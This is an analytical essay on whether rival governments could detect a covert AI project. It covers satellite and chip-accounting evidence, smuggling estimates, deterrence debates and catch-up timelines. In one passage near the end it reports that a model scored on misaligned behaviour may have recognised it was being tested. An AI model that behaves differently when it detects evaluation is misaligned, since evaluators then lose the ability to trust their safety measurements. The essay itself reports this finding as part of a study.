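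The counts of data centres come from a 2023 estimate that probably misses some, especially in China. In electricity records, as in pictures, a data centre can be hard to tell from other facilities. It draws power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. An investigator would also need the power company's help to see the records and permission to fly an aircraft over the site, but could use a satellite without either.

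Direct evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that recognises data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that finds 30 per cent of such sites would still miss all four about 24 per cent of the time. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

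A perfect detection rate for large sites also does not measure false alarms. If analysts ran a classifier on a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have about 10,000 false leads to check, many times the number of real data centres above 10 megawatts. A satellite search is therefore most useful for producing a list of candidates that other evidence can narrow down.

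As chips improve, sites below the threshold will also be able to hold more computing power. Epoch expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site could hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,400 at Omaha's current level.

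Better algorithms also reduce the need for compute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers will eventually be able to go beyond the current frontier without big data centres. That seems right, but rivals with big data centres would benefit from the same improvements, so a small hidden project could reach today's frontier and still be far behind them.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. There is no known case to test either judgement against.

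### Counting the chips

Investigators can also use chip production to estimate the maximum number of chips a hidden cluster could contain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Investigators can therefore estimate how many chips exist and subtract those whose owners they know.

Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 20.2 million chips worldwide in Epoch's data. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A single secret project would have to acquire all of those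 to hold about 5 per cent of the world total.

The million is a judgement rather than a count. The stricter ceiling is the full 4.5 million, or 22 per cent of the total, and even that assumes the 15.7 million chips are still with their recorded owners. An owner can resell chips or rent them out, and knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's chips. (TechSpot gives 15 per cent as the share that remains hidden, but the first reading fits better, since Epoch's survey covered only very large sites.)

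AI chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how much such accounts can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, public evidence covers less than half of the trade.

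The known buyers of chips are not always the final ones. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, followed 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth only $13.4 million, enough for a few hundred H100s. Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tracing those chips to Megaspeed would have identified their owner but revealed little about who controlled them.

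Epoch's smuggling figures show how many chips have escaped export controls, not how large any single hidden cluster is. They still suggest that the ceiling of a million chips is less certain than it seems. The ceiling would be much more reliable if manufacturers and governments tracked each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

### How much a prepared government could divert

The most detailed published estimate of how much compute might escape such a system is in *Plan A*, a proposal that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They would track all new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could monitor.

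In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the agreement began "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure falls outside this range.

The estimate assumes that China prepares competently, starting a year ahead, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. Under this estimate, American officials could still be quite suspicious. They might have satellite pictures, missing invoices and a nervous informant but no conclusive evidence, as was the case with Sverdlovsk in 1980, when they had several kinds of evidence.

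The same percentage range can mean very different amounts of hardware. It would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, but 200,000 to 2.8 million of the about 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes by the start of 2029. According to a reply in the comments on the group's follow-up post, its median of 1.5 million does not yet account for the chance of detection. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

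Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write some of the plan, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would find most of these in giant data centres and trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

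These figures look optimistic compared with the 15 per cent that Epoch has located, but public researchers lack the companies' records and inspectors with a right of entry. Smuggling is a better comparison. Epoch's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent, and this smuggling took place despite export controls that the United States was trying to enforce. The plan's much lower range is plausible only if both governments cooperate far more than they do now.

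Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips fairly well because so few factories make them. They think finding existing chips is the part most likely to fail, as it is with old stocks of bomb material. But a hidden stock of chips, unlike plutonium, loses value within a few years as newer chips overtake it.

### A known building with a secret purpose

A government could use a commercial data centre for secret work instead of a hidden one, much as the Soviet Union used real civilian laboratories as cover for Biopreparat. Satellites would show the data centre and chip accountants would correctly name its owner, so neither the million-chip ceiling nor the 1.4 per cent estimate would limit the project.

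Google's Omaha site shows how little outsiders know about who uses a data centre. Epoch can estimate the site's power, cost and compute, and believes it knows which four types of Google chip are inside. But it lists Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user. If researchers cannot confirm which part of Google uses a well-known site in Nebraska, they will not be able to tell from an overhead image of a data centre in another country whether one of its customers is an army.

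Ownership records can at least indicate where to look. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres as having ties to the military, the defence industry or sanctioned bodies. Some caution is warranted because Strider sells this kind of intelligence to clients. A tie is also far from proof of military use, because large Chinese companies often have both civilian and state customers.

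The same problem affects chips that the United States sells to China legally. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American think tank IAPS, concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or what for, so some of them will help military users whom the rules are supposed to exclude. Users are even harder to identify when they rent supercomputer time, as in the Chinese military tender that McFaul and Bresnick describe.

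Inspectors could learn more if an agreement let them inside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which cameras watch the machines, separate instruments measure their power and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared calculations to check the results. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the chips off and inspectors would check that they stayed off. No government has accepted anything so intrusive for its AI data centres. Without such access, an outsider would mainly need someone who knows what the computers are doing, such as an engineer, a manager or a contractor.

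### Research that needs few chips

An AI project also has to develop its methods, and much of that work needs very little hardware. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical trace and research needs relatively few chips.

Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Most people don't own that much computing capacity, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

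This figure counts inventions regardless of their importance. Engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods help much more at large scale. A secret team could therefore invent methods almost invisibly, as GCHQ's three cryptographers did, but would need much more compute to find out which ones improve a leading model. Scher's comparison is also more convincing for atomic bombs than for germ weapons or ciphers, which could be just as hard to recognise from outside.

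Skilled people may be easier to watch than small groups of chips. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced AI. The number could be as low as thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions, counting every software engineer. An intelligence service could plausibly notice if several hundred of those technical staff changed jobs together. It would have fewer people to watch if AI systems came to do most of the research. Scher thinks this may happen, and expects the balance between human and AI work to shift substantially within the next several years.

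Proposals for AI agreements already rely on such people, though less often than on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of them from 2025. Six include satellite surveillance, five include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Only two would monitor where researchers work.

Scher suggests giving whistleblowers secure ways to report a secret project, large rewards, and asylum that also covers their families. The model for the rewards is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum probably matters more for reporting secret state work than for reporting fraud, because a bank employee can go to court if the bank retaliates, whereas Pasechnik had to leave the Soviet Union before he could safely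 describe Biopreparat.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the treaty banning chemical weapons already allows at declared plants. Scher suggests that the researcher's government might supervise these interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That safeguard could defeat the purpose, since few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

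Research usually leaves notes, code and records of experiments, which inspectors could search for if they had a warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a model for this, since it lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No member has ever used that right, so there is no evidence of how well it would work against a government determined to refuse.

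### Whether a rival could see enough to deter

Visibility matters most to people who want governments to deter one another from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the project could give the rival overwhelming power. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. MAIM can work only if each side can tell roughly what the other is doing.

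In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can judge a rival's progress in AI. He argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of it, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. A breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it, and the work could be spread across many laboratories. Spying closely enough to judge progress would also let a state steal the rival's methods, so it could provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

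Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. DeepSeek was a commercial company that released its models publicly. If analysts could misjudge its progress, they would probably do worse with a secret state laboratory.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to obtain their information. They also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

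The evidence on cooling and power supports what Hendrycks and Khoja say about the buildings. It suggests that a rival would notice a new site the size of Omaha, and probably one a tenth as large unless someone had disguised it. But Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A company could begin that in an existing data centre without changing anything outside the building. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the AI safety institute MIRI, similarly argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them.

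The argument therefore depends more on spies than on satellites. Spies could plausibly uncover such a project, since Soviet agents followed the Manhattan Project from its first months. Lax security at commercial laboratories is weaker support, because a government that expected sabotage would have strong reason to protect its most important project much better.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has 20 large AI data centres and does the forbidden research in one of them. If a rival's agents had a 90 per cent chance of correctly identifying that one and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing each of the others, they would raise on average 0.9 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of their accusations would be wrong. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and appearing to Washington to be racing for superintelligence.

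Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their policy. This is a fair defence of the policy when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it does not make the rival's project easier to see, and a mistake does more harm under a policy that calls for sabotage. *Against racing to AGI*, which is more sympathetic to deterrence, predicts that it would slow progress rather than stop it permanently, partly because future projects will need less conspicuous hardware.

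The first Soviet atomic test was a definite event, which the Americans detected by catching its debris on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for detecting a superintelligence, and that governments may accept only gradually that someone has built one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals agree on inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards such an agreement, but until governments reach one, each side would have to rely on its spies' evidence to decide whether to attack.

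## How fast a covert AI project could advance

The faster a covert AI project moves, the less time a rival has to check its spies' reports before deciding how to respond. How long the project takes depends on its goal. A government that adapts an existing model for its armed forces could have a working prototype within months. Matching the leading companies in secret, with far fewer chips, would probably take years unless the project stole their work. To surpass them, the project would also need methods they lacked, or they would have to slow down.

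### Adapting an existing model

A government that adapts an existing AI model starts with software that already works, which is how Project Maven went from approval to first use in eight months. Some capable models are free to download, so a secret project may not need a supplier. Making the adapted model dependable in combat takes longer.

Commercial models learn largely from public text and images, but few sonar recordings of submarines or infrared pictures of camouflaged missile launchers are public. The armed forces have to collect such examples themselves and find people with security clearances to label them. Enemies also change how they hide, so old examples become less useful.

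Testing can take even longer. Suppose officers want to be 95 per cent confident that a targeting system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. Testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a dangerous error, because a system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 5 per cent chance of passing that many. At ten trials a day, this would take ten months. Secrecy makes testing harder, because outsiders can see large field exercises, and simulations used instead may leave out the conditions that cause errors.

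The model may be out of date by then. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model in 2026, starting in June, and their scores on its own capability index rose from 169.9 to 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A team that spent ten months testing the June version would then have a model at least two versions old. If the team switched to a newer one, it would have to repeat much of the testing.

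The software also has to work with existing sensors, radios and classified networks, and officers have to learn when to trust it. The Amber drone flew after two years, but its descendant took about a decade more to enter regular service. A secret AI project could similarly have impressive software years before it had a useful weapon.

### Why a hidden project might be slow

In one branch of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario setting out its Plan A, China secretly tries to build advanced AI despite its agreement with the United States. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, 400 times as many. About half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the gap in research computing is closer to 200-fold.

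With so little hardware, the project could run far fewer experiments than its open competitors. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI Futures Project puts the chance of success in its covert-project branch below 10 per cent, because the project would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough.

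Plan A would also help a cheat, because it makes all AI research public. The group therefore wants most progress to come from adding chips rather than from new algorithms, because a covert project can copy ideas but not data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while it works. The scenario calls this a potential "huge gift" to covert projects, and the American and Chinese leaders eventually agree to ban it after threatening each other. The critique objects that the plan has no better procedure for settling such disputes. That weakness also matters for covert projects, because they could still use any results they had read before a ban.

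Readers of the group's blog raised two other objections. One argued that China might benefit even from a failed covert project, because the agreement would slow the United States. But the agreement would do that whether or not China cheated, so this better explains why China might sign than why it would run a secret project. The other expected analogue computers to become millions of times more efficient than today's chips and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. If that happened, a small building could hold enough computing power to cast doubt on the estimate. The comment gives little evidence for such a large gain, and open competitors could use the same machines.

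### Why it might be fast

Better methods could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Forecasters had expected much larger training runs. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group as Plan A, imagined a leading company using 10²⁷ operations for a model in late 2025 and then building data centres for a run of 10²⁸.

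A covert project could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about six days. Even 10,000, close to the number at the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, would take nine or ten months.

Besides the final training run, developers use chips to test ideas, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A covert project might therefore copy a known method quickly but lack the hardware to develop the next one.

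Reinforcement learning offers another possible shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but 机器之心 reports that o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o only 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a secret team could improve a free model without repeating the first stage. The result might be less reliable. In Anthropic's automated tests, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan sees this as evidence that heavy reinforcement learning on a weak model is riskier, but considers it preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 may have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

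### How long a 400-fold gap would take to offset

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C. They then related that score to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises a model's score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 by comparing larger and smaller models trained with the same methods, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

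If a covert project has a compute gap of G, efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and a share s of those gains reaches the project, the time it needs to offset the gap is

T = ln G / (s × ln g)

A share of one half means that the project improves by the square root of six each year, or about 2.4-fold.

| Assumption | Years to offset a 400-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Sixfold gains, all of which reach the project | 3.3 |
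| The same gains, each arriving a year late | 4.3 |
| Gains worth only threefold a year with few chips | 5.5 |
| Half of the sixfold gains reach the project | 6.7 |
| A quarter of the sixfold gains reach the project | 13.4 |

On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a 400-fold difference in training compute is worth about one point, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Leading models have improved by 0.55 points a year, but better algorithms alone would have added only about 0.3. If those rates continued and the project never acquired more chips, it would take 3.3 years to reach what the larger stock of chips could do at the start. By then it would be about 1.8 points behind the leading models, up from about one point when it began.

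The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It relies on three families of Meta's Llama models, which give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The project would offset the gap in a year and a half at 50-fold, but never with no improvement. A different way of choosing the leading models gives about ninefold a year, which would offset the gap in 2.7 years.

More recent evidence is mixed. The research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than before. The rise in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

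Another calculation gives some support to the simple formula. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new AI capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' compute would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research, so the limit would cut this about fourfold. At sixfold a year, the formula gives a delay of ten months. But Larsen and Dean also helped write Plan A, so their estimate is not an independent check on its assumptions.

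The formula suggests that Plan A's estimate of more than a decade holds only if the covert project misses most of the new methods, or if a decisive advantage is much harder to achieve than catching up. Both conditions are plausible, and both could be true.

### Advances that stay secret, need scale or get stolen

A covert AI project could use the algorithmic advances that other researchers publish, but leading companies keep many methods to themselves, and the project would have to rediscover or steal those. It might also find a method that nobody else had, but outsiders could discover it independently within a few years, as they did with public-key cryptography after GCHQ had invented it in secret.

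Some methods also work much better in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model at a time. In the example, the design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this effect barely distorts companies' estimates of their own progress, because they probably measure it every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

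That reassurance applies less to a covert project, which would copy methods that other people chose because they worked at large scale. How much this matters depends on the size of the project's training runs. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could match the runs behind most recent Claude models, so it would lose little. A team with a few hundred chips could not match them, and might also reject a valuable idea because it looked useless in a small test.

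Theft would change the timetable most. Stealing companies' methods would bring the project closer to the 3.3-year case, though it would have to keep stealing to stay there. Stealing a finished model would give the project that model's abilities at once, if it had enough chips to run the model. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, judge that leading American laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and that securing the supply chain for a government project would take years. A government might therefore have to choose between starting a secret project quickly and protecting it from theft by rivals.

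The critique of *AI 2040* puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If that is right, a Chinese government that cut a secret team off from the country's companies could lose more than the eight months it needs to make up. It would do better to let the companies work openly and run a small secret project alongside them that used their results.

### Research done by AI

A project could also use AI systems to do its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check what caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that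 METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. AI agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because the company benefited from the same technique a year later. This seems at least as plausible as the idea that AI agents doing research caused the speedup, and it would make the doubling weaker evidence that a secret team could rely on such agents.

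If AI systems could do research well, fewer people would need to know about a covert project. At the higher leak rate used earlier for people who understand a secret, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance of exposure within ten years from 98 to 18 per cent. That leak rate is little more than a guess, but having fewer insiders clearly lowers the risk.

This secrecy would leave the project with few chips. AI systems doing research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. The project's best chance of passing the leading companies would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without extra hardware. In the models that Davidson describes, this happens when algorithmic efficiency grows faster than the research effort going into it. But companies with hundreds of times more chips would probably reach that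 stage first, unless governments or the companies themselves had agreed to hold back. A pause on open research would therefore make a small hidden project more valuable than it would be during a race.

### Leads that companies already hide

Private companies have stronger models than the ones they release. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed three internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The September model had already scored 181.8. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November that predicted text better than its best public model.

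Satellite images could not have shown that lead, because the same data centres train both public and unreleased models. Outsiders learned the scores because Anthropic chose to publish them, after OpenAI had released similar information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies use their chips. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams. A covert state project would be unlikely to publish such reports or give outside evaluators that access.

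A company may gain a hidden lead in AI before any military does. A government could then contract for access to the company's unreleased model instead of building its own, and would need to hide only how it used the model. This would be much faster than starting a separate project, but the company's staff might find out and object, as Google's did over Project Maven.

### The chance of a government-led project

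*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop on whether the American government would lead the development of the first AI that could make leading research teams' work on algorithms ten times faster. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. In principle, judges would test for this speed-up by comparing what teams achieve in one week with the system against what they achieve in ten weeks without modern AI, not knowing which was which.

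A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished version. Regulating a company or buying its model later did not qualify. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would first build the system by the end of 2035.

Their median estimates averaged 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. Participants thought the most likely arrangement was a government-led group of laboratories, at 14 per cent, followed by a single private contractor, at 9. If the government did lead, they gave the armed forces or intelligence agencies a 46 per cent chance of controlling the project, which implies about 16 per cent overall. The government could lead a project openly, so none of these figures is the chance of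 a covert one.

Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, including the atomic bomb and the computer. Weighting the five categories of innovation equally gave a 59 per cent chance of government leadership, but the group's average estimate was well below that. The history of AI suggested a lower chance, since the government had led only 23 per cent of the notable AI developments in the data. Discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, so the average reflects what the 11 participants already believed.

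They doubted that the government would lead, partly because a company might build such a system without anything conspicuous happening. Officials could realise its importance too late to start their own project.
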